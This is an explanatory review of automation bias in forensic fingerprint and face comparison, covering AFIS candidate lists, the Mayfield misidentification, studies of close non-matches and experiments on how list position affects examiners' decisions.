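# Automation bias in forensic comparison: how software suggestions affect examiners' decisions

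## How software enters a forensic comparison

Forensic comparison means judging whether two items come from the same source, such as a fingerprint on a window frame and a suspect's finger, a bullet and a gun, or a recorded voice and a known speaker. A trained examiner studies both items, forms an opinion and may have to defend it in court. Before computers, examiners mostly compared evidence with people the police already suspected. Software can now suggest a suspect by searching a database, ranking the entries by their similarity to the evidence and showing a number beside each one. The examiner therefore often begins with a possible answer on screen.

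Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own examination of the evidence. The opportunity for it depends on the stage at which the output appears and what the examiner does with it. Fingerprint comparison is a natural example, since fingerprint search software dates from the 1970s.

### From the mark to the report

When a burglar leaves part of a fingerprint on a window frame, examiners call it a mark or, in American usage, a latent print. *Welcome to the latent print examination process map*, an interactive guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the four stages of the laboratory examination, abbreviated ACE-V: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. In analysis, the examiner studies the mark alone, noting how much detail it holds, what surface it was on and how pressure distorted it, and then analyses the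 known print separately. In comparison, the examiner looks at the two side by side. In evaluation, the examiner weighs how they agree and differ and reaches a conclusion, which a second examiner may then verify.

*Defining AFIS Latent Print "Lights-Out"* (Meagher and Dvornychenko, 2011) describes the steps that most agencies followed before using the software. The examiner first discarded marks with too little detail to be useful, then compared the rest with the prints of people known to have been at the scene, including victims and anyone with a legitimate reason to be there. If nobody matched, the examiner decided which marks were worth searching for in a database.

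An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) runs the database search. Newer systems, called automated biometric identification systems (ABIS), also store palm prints, faces or irises. The examiner scans the mark, enhances the image if necessary and plots its minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. Plotting takes 5 to 20 minutes. The examiner can also limit the search to part of the database by filtering on, for example, finger or pattern type. The output therefore depends on human judgement from the start, because a misplaced minutia can lower the true source's score and a wrong filter can exclude that person from the search.

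By 2011, some agencies let software do the plotting, with no examiner checking the result. This saves time, but accuracy falls with image quality. Meagher and Dvornychenko point out that the examiner must therefore recognise which marks are too poor for automatic plotting. *Next Generation Identification system* (Tom, Knorr and Davis, 2022) reports that the FBI Laboratory ran validation studies of its national system with several encoding methods before deciding on its casework practice.

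An AFIS can compare a mark with tens of millions of stored prints in seconds, which no person could do. It returns a candidate list of the entries it finds most similar, usually in ranked order. The laboratory decides how long the list should be. OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendations for the Use of Automated Biometric Identification Systems (ABIS)* (2026), guidance from a US body that drafts forensic standards, treats length as a trade-off between the success rate of searches and the agency's resources. The screen may show each candidate's rank and score. It may also show lines or points for the minutiae that the software has paired between the two prints. This feature does more of the examiner's job than the list does, because comparison consists of finding corresponding detail. OSAC recommends that laboratories write guidelines for its use, drawing on the vendor's information about the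 system's limitations.

The examiner now compares the mark with the candidates and usually reaches one of three conclusions, which the AAFS Standards Board (2023) defined for American laboratories in a draft of its *Standard for Friction Ridge Examination Conclusions*. An identification means the observations support a common source substantially more strongly than different sources, so that the examiner would not expect the same arrangement of features in a print from anyone else. An exclusion means the two prints did not come from the same source. "Inconclusive" means the observations favour neither a common source nor different sources. The draft also has two intermediate grades, inconclusive with similarities and inconclusive with dissimilarities, and requires examiners to state any conclusion as an opinion, not as a fact. The board published the first edition of the standard in 2025.

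An examiner working through an AFIS candidate list may record "No Hit", and OSAC wants laboratories to explain how that differs from an exclusion. "No Hit" can mean that the true source is not in the database, that the software ranked the true source too low to make the list, or that the examiner saw the right print but passed over it.

If the examiner identifies a candidate, a second examiner verifies the identification. In some agencies the second examiner knows what the first concluded, while others use blind verification to withhold it. Agency policy also determines which conclusions need verifying and what happens when two examiners disagree, according to a version of the process map published by NIJ, the research arm of the US Justice Department. The examiner then reports to the investigator and may testify. For the case record, OSAC recommends keeping every candidate's score and rank,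 the decision on each, and a list of the candidates each examiner opened. Without that list, nobody can tell afterwards whether an examiner opened twenty candidates or only two.

### Four kinds of output

Software output reaches examiners in four forms, and they make different claims.

A *ranked list* shows only that some database entries resemble the mark more than others do. It will normally have a top candidate whether or not the true source is in the database. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, note that most searches in real casework find no match. The first candidate on most lists is therefore the wrong person.

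A *similarity score* is a number that the software assigns to each pair of prints. It is not the probability that the two prints share a source. Its meaning depends on the system, and a score that stands out in a small database may be ordinary in a large one.

Software produces a *match label* by applying a threshold to a score. Police agencies have long used thresholds for full sets of ten fingerprints taken at arrest. The system declares an identification if the score is above an upper threshold and an exclusion if it is below a lower one, and a person reviews the cases in between. Agencies call this "lights-out" operation because nobody needs to be in the room. Marks from crime scenes are smaller and less clear, and it is often unknown which finger left them or how they are oriented. Meagher and Dvornychenko set out seven levels of automation for searching these marks and thought that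 only the first two, which automate the preparation of the search, were practical at the time or soon after. At the third level, the software makes the identification and a human expert only verifies it. They warned that the score could then bias the verification.

OSAC now has rules for laboratories that release search results to investigators as leads before a qualified examiner has looked at them. Each lead should carry a warning that it is not sufficient for an arrest, a warrant or a charge, and the laboratory must not call it an identification.

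The fourth form is a *calculated strength of evidence*, usually a likelihood ratio. This is how many times more probable the findings are if two items share a source than if they do not. It bears on the examiner's final question much more directly than a rank does, and an examiner who adopts it leaves more of the evaluation to the software.

Face searches produce the same kinds of list and score. An investigator submits an image of an unknown person, the probe, and the software compares it with a gallery of mugshots, licence photographs or social media pictures. The investigator has no minutiae to plot, and the probe is often blurred, badly lit or shows only part of the face. Many systems also display biographical details beside each candidate, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), an experiment with members of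 the public. The person using the software may be a reviewer rather than a facial examiner. Examiners are specialists who make detailed comparisons and may testify, while reviewers check search results and often have less training. Many agencies don't require users of the software to have any training in facial recognition, and few users have had any.

### Who is doing the deciding

Software output of any kind can support an examiner's judgement or displace it, depending partly on how the work is divided. Dror and Mnookin (2010), in *The Use of Technology in Human Expert Domains*, distinguished three modes of cooperation between experts and technology, which Dror and Wertheim summarise. In the simplest, the expert hands over a chore to save time, as with a calculator. In the second, each contributes something the other cannot, as when a doctor interprets an X-ray. In the third, the technology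 largely determines the result and the expert has a secondary role, as with a breath test for alcohol, which produces its result more or less on its own. Hefetz (2025), in *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, calls these modes offloading, collaborative partnership and subservient use, and describes the last as deference that suspends critical scrutiny.

As designed, an AFIS search belongs in the second mode, because the software does a search the examiner could not do and the examiner decides. But the mode depends on how the examiner works as much as on the design. An examiner who glances at the first candidate, sees a high score and looks for confirming detail has moved towards the third mode, even if the software and the written procedure have not changed.

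Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, proposed a six-level scale that makes explicit when an algorithm is used, from no algorithm to complete reliance on one. Up to Level 2, the examiner's opinion is the main basis of the conclusion, and any algorithm serves as a check after the examiner has formed that opinion. From Level 3 upwards, the algorithm is the main basis. A candidate list does not fit the scale well because it always comes before the comparison, even in a laboratory that regards its examiners as entirely in charge.

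### Automation bias and its neighbours

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied pilots. They defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) quote the full definition in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software. The definition covers two kinds of error.

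People make a *commission error* when they act on a wrong suggestion. An examiner makes one by identifying the first candidate on a list as the source when it is only a close non-match (a very similar print from someone else). The FBI's false identification of Brandon Mayfield after the 2004 Madrid bombings began with a candidate list.

An *omission error* happens when people miss something because the software failed to flag it. In a fingerprint search, the true source may be ranked 15th on the candidate list with a low score, so the examiner looks at it for only a few seconds and misses the match. Or the true source may be missing from the list because the mark was badly encoded, and the examiner records "No Hit" even though a second search with different minutiae would have found the person. Omissions attract less attention than false identifications because there is no wrongly identified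 person to object.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both kinds of error and tied them to attention. They connected automation bias with complacency, in which people check less when several tasks compete for their attention. They concluded that automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. If that holds for forensic work, telling staff to be careful, or adding a second person who sees the same screen, would not be enough to protect a laboratory. But the review covered automated aids in general, and a year later Dror and Wertheim wrote that nobody had yet studied the bias that an AFIS might introduce.

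*Contextual bias* is the influence of case information that has no bearing on the comparison, such as a suspect's criminal record. In a 2006 experiment by Dror and Charlton, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. In principle, laboratories can prevent this bias by keeping such information from the examiner. Software output is harder to deal with because it does bear on the comparison. A competent algorithm usually gives the true source a high score, so an examiner who ignored every score would discard useful evidence. OSAC asks laboratories to balance the accuracy gained by showing rank and score against the potential for bias, and suggests hiding both from a second examiner. A face search that shows a score next to an arrest record exposes its user to both automation bias and contextual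 bias.

Examiners can also rely too little on software. Psychologists use *algorithm aversion* to mean reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it outperforms people. In paid forecasting tasks, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, including most of those who had also seen it beat the human forecaster. The participants were not examiners, but Swofford and Champod describe a similar reluctance among forensic practitioners, whose responses to statistical methods have ranged from passive scepticism to outright opposition. An examiner who distrusts a program that calculates the strength of evidence could still rely heavily on candidate lists after using them every day for twenty years.

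### Sorting and measuring the errors

Aversion is an attitude, whereas the following terms describe what an examiner does with a particular output. *Over-reliance* means accepting output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting output that is right. An *override* is any decision that departs from the output, rightly or wrongly.

| | Examiner agrees with the software | Examiner disagrees (an override) |
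|---|---|---|
| **Software right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance: a true match missed, or a false one declared |
| **Software wrong** | Over-reliance: a false match declared, or a true one missed | Correct decision; the examiner has caught the error |

The table fits match labels best. It is harder to apply to a list of twenty candidates, because the first candidate is not labeled as the source and a researcher has to decide what counts as agreeing with the list. An inconclusive decision also doesn't fit any of the table's columns. Agreement is weak evidence that an examiner relied on the software, since an examiner who accepts a wrong "match" label might have made the same mistake unaided. A good experiment therefore also shows examiners comparable pairs without the software's output.

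Error counts alone can mislead too, because they mix two things: how well a person tells mated pairs (same source) from non-mated pairs (different sources), and how readily the person says "same". Signal detection theory separates them. The hit rate is the share of mated pairs that the person calls "same", and the false alarm rate is the share of non-mated pairs that the person calls "same". Then

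d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]/2

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is zero for someone who is guessing and rises with the ability to tell the pairs apart. The criterion, c, is zero when the person leans neither way, negative when "same" comes easily and positive when it comes reluctantly.

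In an invented example, an examiner working alone calls 84% of mated pairs and 16% of non-mated pairs "same", which gives a d' of about 2 and a c of 0. When the software labels every pair a "match", the rates rise to 93% and 31%. The examiner still distinguishes mated from non-mated pairs about equally well, with a d' of about 2, but is more willing to answer "same", so c falls to about −0.5 and false identifications nearly double. Software that supplied useful information would raise d' instead. The formulas assume a choice between two answers, so studies that allow "inconclusive" must either exclude those responses or count them as one of the two.

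Neither measure catches every effect of a bias, because a bias can change how an examiner reaches a decision without changing the decision. Dror and Wertheim take this point from Dror's earlier work, which models a decision as evidence accumulating towards a threshold. Suppose an examiner identifies a candidate once the evidence reaches 10 units. A clear mark supplies 14 and first place on the list adds 2, so the output influences the examiner but doesn't change the answer. If the same candidate is near the bottom of the list, which takes 2 away, the examiner still makes the identification. But if a smudged mark and a close non-match supply only 9, the 2 units for first place produce a false identification. A laboratory that tests its examiners only on clear prints could therefore find no errors, even though rank and score were affecting every comparison.

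## Why large database searches turn up convincing wrong candidates

Database searches routinely return wrong candidates that closely resemble the mark, and some would be hard to judge even for an examiner immune to automation bias. The software selects the entries most similar to the mark, so when the true source is not in the database, every candidate it returns is a look-alike.

### How many wrong candidates to expect

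Suppose police search a gallery of 10 million entries, and the software returns every entry that scores above its match threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs of samples from different sources that score above that threshold. If that rate is one in a million, the search will return about 10 wrong candidates (10,000,000 × 0.000001).

Suppose also that the true source is in the gallery half the time and that the software always finds a source who is there. The average search then passes 0.5 right candidates and 10 wrong ones, so only about 5% of the passing candidates are right (0.5 out of 10.5). More generally,

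share of passing candidates that are right = ph / (ph + Nf)

where N is the number of entries, f is the false match rate, p is the chance that the source is in the gallery and h is the chance that the software finds a source who is there. With the same software and the same threshold, the share depends heavily on the size of the gallery:

| Entries searched | Wrong candidates per search | Share of passing candidates that are right |
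|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 1 million | 1 | 33% |
| 10 million | 10 | 5% |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.5% |

An agency can offset growth in the gallery by raising the threshold. At a false match rate of one in 100 million, the search of 10 million entries would again return an average of 0.1 wrong candidates. But true sources with poor images also score low, so a higher threshold excludes some of them and h falls.

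The assumption that the software always finds the source is generous. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, reported that the correct source appeared in the top ten results for only 41.7% of the prints submitted to an AFIS in one study. The "half the time" assumption may be generous too. CSAFE also summarised 2018 casework at the Houston Forensic Science Center, in which 22% of the prints entered into AFIS led to potential identifications. Replacing 0.5 with 0.22 lowers the share of right candidates from 5% to about 2%. The calculation also assumes that the false match rate in the gallery is the same as the rate measured in a test, although image quality and the make-up of the population can change it.

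Many fingerprint searches set no minimum similarity score and return a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 20. As the database grows, the list stays the same length, but the wrong candidates on it look more like the searched print. The best wrong candidate among a thousand people is roughly a one-in-a-thousand resemblance, and among 10 million, roughly one in 10 million. The FBI's database grew from about 58 million people in 2009 to about 128 million in 2021, or 1.28 billion fingers, according to draft instructions for the *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*. Search algorithms also improved greatly over that period. Better software is more likely to find the true source, but when that person isn't in the database, it is also better at finding the most similar wrong print. *Supporting Statement A* (2022), a planning document for the same study, raises the concern that examiners now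 face harder comparisons as a result.

### What a selected resemblance is worth

Two people's prints might resemble a mark equally well, to a degree that only one non-mated print in a million reaches. Detectives found the first person because a witness saw him at the scene, and software found the second by searching a database of 10 million entries. If the first man is innocent, the resemblance is a one-in-a-million coincidence. But the search selects the closest prints in the database, where about ten innocent people would have prints that resemble the mark this well.

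The two cases differ in the odds before anyone looks at the prints. If a true source always shows this much resemblance, finding it multiplies the odds by about a million for either person. Suppose the witness gave the first man a one-in-ten chance of being the source, or odds of 1 to 9. The resemblance raises them to about 111,000 to 1. For the second person, the starting point is an even chance that the source is in the gallery at all. Shared among 10 million entries, that gives him a chance of 1 in 20 million, which the resemblance raises to odds of only about 1 to 20, the same 5% as before. The same resemblance therefore makes a much weaker case against the person whom the search selected. Identifying him requires further evidence, such as agreement in parts of the print that the search did not use, or a reason to think that he was in the area.

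Examiners also risk counting the same evidence twice. An examiner marks a few minutiae, the software returns a print with a similar arrangement, and the examiner then finds that the arrangement corresponds. This correspondence confirms little more than that the software worked. *Hidden Multiple Comparisons Increase Forensic Error Rates*, a set of lecture slides, therefore encourages defence lawyers to find out which databases the laboratory searched and whether examiners had the results from the start.

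### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations, recovered fingerprints from the bag and sent images of them to other countries through Interpol. Eight weeks after the bombings, the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, over one of the prints, which another man had left. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General interviewed about 70 people, consulted three outside fingerprint examiners and published its review of the case in 2006.

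Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's latent print unit, plotted seven minutiae in the mark and searched three files: people arrested for crimes, people fingerprinted for reasons such as military service, and suspected terrorists. The FBI's system, then called IAFIS, held the prints of more than 47 million people. The review's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* records that the software returned up to 20 scored candidates from each file. Mayfield was fourth on the list from the criminal file, which held his prints because police had arrested him as a teenager in 1985. The list showed no names. Green decided the fourth candidate was the source and, following the unit's usual practice, stopped comparing the mark with the others. The true source, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, was not in the database.

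Green charted 15 minutiae that the mark and Mayfield's print appeared to share. The resemblance was real for ten of them, which were so similar in position, direction and the number of ridges in between that other FBI examiners later used the same ten points to identify Daoud. In its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the Inspector General's office called this extremely unusual. It found no systematic study of such coincidences, only reports of different people sharing at most eight or nine minutiae in sequence. Kenneth Moses, an outside expert who also took the print for Mayfield's, later said he had never seen or read of two people sharing even eight. Examiners rely on this kind of expectation about other people's prints when they make an identification, but a search of 47 million people can turn up a resemblance that an examiner would not otherwise see in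 a career.

The remaining five minutiae were not in Daoud's print. The mark was blurred or ambiguous at those places, and Green had plotted none of them before the search. The Inspector General's office concluded that Green had read them into the mark from Mayfield's clear print, an error it called circular reasoning. After seeing Mayfield's print, Green also changed the type or location of five of his original seven points, each time making them match it more closely. Daoud's print later showed that four of those five had been right the first time.

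The whole upper left part of the mark did not match Mayfield's print, which was evidence against the identification. Green explained that part as a separate touch, possibly by someone else. His unit chief, Michael Wieners, told investigators that this area gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation.

John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, verified the identification knowing that a colleague had already made it. Wieners agreed without doing a full examination, and later admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased him. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed dissimilarities, but neither did a full comparison.

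The Spanish police compared the prints themselves and reported a negative result on 13 April. Two days later, the FBI's examiners reaffirmed that they were "absolutely confident" without finding out why the Spanish police disagreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, Moses, the court-appointed reviewer, agreed with the FBI's identification. The same day, the Spanish police announced that they had identified Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

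The Inspector General's office took Moses's agreement as a reason not to blame the FBI's verification procedure, since he was an outsider with no FBI colleagues to please. But Moses also knew the FBI's answer before he began, and that knowledge may have influenced his conclusion.

The role of automation bias is less clear. Several members of an expert panel convened by the FBI thought that the power of the computer match had influenced Green, but the Inspector General's office rejected "excessive faith" in the software as a cause. Mayfield was fourth on the list, most searches ended without an identification, and Green had searched at least seven other marks from Madrid without identifying anyone. These facts count against simple deference to the top candidate, but not against a subtler influence from the list. The effect of selection is much better documented. IAFIS worked as intended in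 retrieving very similar prints, which are the ones most likely to confuse an examiner.

Ken Smith, a member of that panel, had spent 14 years on a certification board that investigated erroneous identifications. He recalled 25 to 30 of them, all but one involving a candidate from a computer search. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many identifications came from searches overall.

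### How often examiners accept a look-alike

*Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) reviews early results from testing examiners on close non-matches. In a 2012 study by Langenburg and colleagues, 158 experts had a false positive rate of 2.2% on a test that included five close non-matches from a search of about 600 million fingerprint images. In 2013, Neumann and colleagues found that 11 of 124 examiners wrongly identified one close non-match. When Liu and colleagues gave the same pair to 29 experienced examiners, 3 made the same mistake.

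Koehler and Liu (2020), in *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, presented a much larger study. They used a mandatory proficiency test taken by 125 fingerprint agencies in China, which contained two close non-matches. The abstract, reproduced in Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020), gives these false positive rates:

- 15.9% on the pair that the two earlier studies had used (17 of 107, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.5% to 24.2%)
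- 28.1% on a new pair (27 of 96, with an interval of 19.4% to 38.2%)

The participants were working fingerprint agencies taking a compulsory test. But the results cover two pairs that the researchers included because they were difficult, and do not measure how often an ordinary search produces such a pair.

Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, came closer to addressing that question. They recruited 156 practising American examiners and took the prints for comparison from searches of the FBI's current system. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports that the researchers collected 150 marks from 23 people and assigned each examiner 80 non-mated and 20 mated pairs, without disclosing the proportions. Some examiners did not finish, but the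 study still gathered 14,224 responses, 11,394 of them on non-mated pairs.

| Examiner's response | Non-mated pairs | Mated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 0.2% (wrong) | 62.6% (right) |
| Exclusion | 69.8% (right) | 4.2% (wrong) |
| Inconclusive | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| Mark of no value | 17.2% | 15.8% |

The 0.2% amounts to roughly 20 false identifications. One participant made most of them, and no two examiners made the same one. Wrong exclusions were more common, and for 15% of them a second examiner made the same error. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false identifications had increased since an earlier study that used the smaller IAFIS database, and suggested that agencies' precautions may be working.

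The most likely explanation for the gap between 0.2% and 28.1% is that most wrong candidates are fairly easy to reject and a few are very hard. In the American study, about 75 examiners judged each of the 151 non-mated pairs. A pair as deceptive as Koehler and Liu's second one would have misled around 20 of them, but no pair misled more than one. The sample therefore probably contained no pairs that difficult. If the 151 pairs were a random sample of what searches return, such pairs could still make up as much as 2% of candidates without any appearing in the sample. The two studies also differ in country and setting, which could account for some of the gap.

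The 0.2% rate applies to each comparison, and a search involves several. An examiner who compared a mark with 20 wrong candidates, at a 0.2% risk each time, would have about a 4% chance of making at least one false identification. That overstates the risk for most examiners, because one person made most of the errors and candidates lower on the list usually resemble the mark less. The very hard pairs also mislead many examiners, so even an independent second opinion will miss some of these errors. If 28% of examiners accept a pair, two working independently will both accept it about 8% of the time.

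Training may help, but examiners seldom practise on close non-matches because suitable examples take a long time to find. Eldridge and colleagues therefore built a library of about 5,500 marks from 100 donors, paired with the closest wrong candidates that laboratories could find in their databases. Ten examiners with experience of close non-matches chose areas of skin likely to produce them. They favoured arches, certain other simple patterns and clusters of ridge endings that point the same way, preferably with a small ambiguous feature nearby. The Madrid mark was an arch with a feature of this kind near the bottom. FBI examiners mistook the top of an enclosure, where a ridge splits and rejoins, for a dot.

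### Stricter settings leave harder errors

Face searches have the same problem, and researchers have measured how the difficulty changes with the software's threshold. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested whether 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison could catch the errors when shown pairs of images of different people that four commercial algorithms would wrongly accept as matches.

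The researchers ran each algorithm on passport-style photographs of about 2,090 people and found the thresholds that gave false match rates from one in 1,000 to one in a million. These thresholds marked out three intervals of similarity, and from each the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people, excluding twins. Each volunteer saw the nine pairs from one algorithm, mixed with three pairs that each showed one person, and rated every pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

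| False match rates bounding the interval | Reviewers' false positive rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

(The middle false positive rate follows from the published d' and c.)

The volunteers caught about nine in ten of the errors in the least strict interval and about eight in ten in the strictest. They recognised only 67% of the mated pairs. The small difference in d' between the first two intervals could be due to chance, but the fall in the third is clear.

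Edakoth and colleagues interpret the fall in c as a weaker tendency to answer "different", but the volunteers may not have changed their standards. The researchers used the same mated pairs to calculate all three values, so the hit rate stayed at 67% and c had to fall when false positives rose. The pairs also came in random order, with nothing to show which interval they belonged to. The simplest explanation is that the third set of faces looked more alike.

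Stricter settings still produce fewer errors, because raising the threshold removes the easier errors without making the remaining pairs harder to judge. The errors that remain are the most deceptive ones. Suppose an algorithm compares 10 million non-mated pairs. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, it wrongly accepts 10,000 of them, and at one in 100,000, it accepts 100. If the volunteers' error rates applied throughout each interval, and they missed every error above the one-in-a-million threshold, about 890 false matches would survive their review at the first setting and about 30 at the second. Reviewers would therefore miss nearly 30% of the false matches at the stricter setting, compared with about 9% at the looser one, so an agency should not assume that human review works as well on the few matches that remain.

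Volunteers also accepted more wrong pairs from some algorithms than from others, even though all four algorithms were about equally accurate, each missing no more than 1% of true matches. In the strictest interval, the published figures imply that volunteers accepted about 17% of the wrong pairs from two of the algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth. An agency could in principle choose software whose mistakes people can spot more easily. But each of these percentages comes from only three pairs of faces, so one exceptionally similar pair could change a result considerably. Many more pairs would be needed to show that one algorithm's errors are generally harder to catch.

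Police work could be harder than this test. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, the gallery was tiny by police standards, and the volunteers judged one pair at a time instead of a candidate list. But trained examiners would probably have done better. Nine of the twelve pairs were non-mated, which may have encouraged people to answer "different".

The volunteers saw no score, label or other output from the software, so their mistakes reflect the difficulty of the faces, not automation bias. The fingerprint examiners in Hicklin and colleagues' study worked under similar conditions. The draft instructions listed the finger position, the surface and the method used to develop the mark as information they would receive, but no rank or score. An examiner with a real candidate list faces the same kind of look-alikes and can also see which one the software ranked highest.

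## How the order and length of a candidate list affect examiners

Dror and Wertheim tested whether the ranking itself influences examiners by moving the true match up and down candidate lists and recording how working fingerprint examiners judged it. Their 2011 report to the US Justice Department covers three experiments, and a 2012 journal article covers the first.

### The main experiment

The 23 participants all did casework in forensic laboratories and were qualified to testify. They believed the study's comparisons were casework too. They used software that let them log in remotely, so the researchers could alter the lists without anyone noticing. The secrecy mattered because people who know they are in a study of bias tend to behave differently.

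The researchers chose 160 marks of medium or low quality, since bias has more effect on unclear images. They used a NIST algorithm to search about 3,000 sets of prints, and produced a list of 10 candidates for half of the marks and 20 for the rest. Then they either left the true match out of the list or inserted it in one of four places:

- top (first)
- high (second of 10, or third of 20)
- low (8th of 10, or 15th of 20)
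- bottom (last)

Different examiners received different versions of the list for the same mark. They had to judge every candidate as an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive, even after finding a match. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200. The true match was present in 1,832 of the 3,680 lists.

### Missed matches

Examiners missed 502 of the 1,832 true matches (27.4%), either excluding them or calling them inconclusive. Neither the position of the match nor the length of the list made a statistically significant difference.

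| Place of the true match | Comparisons | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 920 | 26.2% |
| High | 304 | 28.3% |
| Low | 304 | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 304 | 26.3% |

(The numbers of comparisons follow from the published error rates.)

Examiners missed 28.6% of the matches listed below first place, about 2 percentage points more than of those listed first. Given the sample size, the true difference could be as large as 6 or 7 points, or examiners could miss slightly fewer matches in the lower positions. A large effect of position on missed matches is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

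Examiners spent significantly longer on the true match when it came first than when the same print was lower down the list. The researchers attribute this to the ranking, which may have led examiners to expect a match at the top. But if examiners worked down the list in order, the time they spent on the first candidate also included getting to know the mark.

Quick comparisons produced more misses, and position mattered more when the comparison was quick. Dror and Wertheim fitted equations for the log-odds of a miss:

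top position: 0.62 − 0.31L

lower positions: 1.97 − 0.59L

where L is the logarithm of the comparison time. For a fairly quick comparison, with L at 4, these give a miss rate of 35% at the top and 41% lower down. The report describes the effect of position as fading when examiners took longer. The equations imply that it reversed: with L at 6, the miss rate is 22% at the top and 17% lower down. The two lines cross at a miss rate of about 29%, close to the average, which helps explain why position had no overall effect.

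These figures don't show that slowing examiners down would prevent misses. The researchers did not control the time spent on each comparison, and they acknowledge that they found only a correlation. An examiner who wrongly sees no correspondence between two prints may move on quickly, in which case the wrong judgement causes the short time rather than resulting from it.

### False identifications near the top

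Examiners made 49 false identifications (0.09% of all comparisons), concentrated in the first two positions on the candidate list. Each step down the list reduced the odds of a false identification by about 35% in lists of 10 and 42% in lists of 20.

Some of these errors may have been clerical, such as a double click. The examiners knew that a list could contain only one true match, so Dror and Wertheim treated any list with two or more identifications as a possible case. Removing those lists left only 12 false identifications. They were still concentrated near the top, but the trend was now statistically significant only in the lists of 10.

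The harder problem is that the top candidates may really have looked more like the mark. The report describes moving only the true match in this experiment. The wrong candidates apparently kept the algorithm's order, so the highest-ranked of them would usually have been the most similar to the mark. Examiners could then have made more mistakes near the top even if they ignored rank. Volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues saw no ranking, yet they more often accepted the wrong face pairs that algorithms had scored highest.

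Dror and Wertheim anticipated this objection and argued that if similarity were responsible, false identifications would occur only in lists without the true match, because the true match would otherwise be the most similar print. That would follow if examiners picked the best candidate on each list, but these examiners had to judge every candidate separately, and they missed more than a quarter of the true matches. An examiner could easily accept a deceptive print near the top and fail to recognise the right one further down, purely because of how the prints looked.

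Four errors in the lists of 20 seem to be clear cases of position bias, since the examiner identified the first or second candidate while the true match was lower down. But all four are among the possible clerical errors, so the examiner must have reported at least two identifications in each of those lists, and one of them may have been the true match. The remaining false identifications in lists that contained a true match all came from lists of 10, and their tendency to fall near the top was not statistically significant.

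### Shuffled lists

The second experiment, which used new marks, came closer to separating the effect of position from that of similarity. The researchers randomly shuffled the candidates in some lists, so that a print's rank no longer reflected its resemblance to the mark. Examiners missed about a quarter of the true matches overall, and the odds of a miss were nearly 50% higher in the shuffled lists. But shuffling also lowered the average score shown beside the true match from about 2,940 to 1,540, so either the order or the score could have caused the increase. Exaggerating the differences between scores in other lists had no significant effect on misses.

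The 31 false identifications in this experiment were again concentrated near the top of the list. Dror and Wertheim did not analyse the shuffled lists separately because there were too few errors, but their figures allow a rough check of whether the errors in those lists were also concentrated near the top. In the lists of 10, which produced 16 of the errors, the odds of a false identification were about 3.4 times higher when the list was shuffled. If half of these lists were shuffled, about 12 of the 16 errors came from the shuffled ones. If those 12 had been spread evenly over the ten places, the odds would have fallen by much less than the 70% per step down the list that the researchers found.

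That is the best evidence in the report that position itself encourages false identifications, but it depends on a small number of errors and an assumption about how many lists were shuffled. Some of the 16 may have been clerical errors, which the researchers did not remove in this experiment. If examiners were more likely to press the wrong button at the start of a list, the same pattern would appear without any bias in their judgement.

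The third experiment varied position, order and scores together, with another new set of marks. Examiners missed 15.6% of the true matches and made 22 false identifications. None of the changes had a significant overall effect on misses. Examiners looked longer at candidates with higher scores. The clearest finding of the first experiment, that examiners spent longer on the true match when it came first, was not significant this time.

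Dror and Wertheim also looked for combinations of factors that predicted misses in the third experiment. Some of the main effects in the resulting model were the opposite of what they had predicted, with more misses after longer comparisons and fewer when the true match was below first place. They cautioned that these effects depended on other factors in the model. Searching many combinations can also produce patterns that are due to chance.

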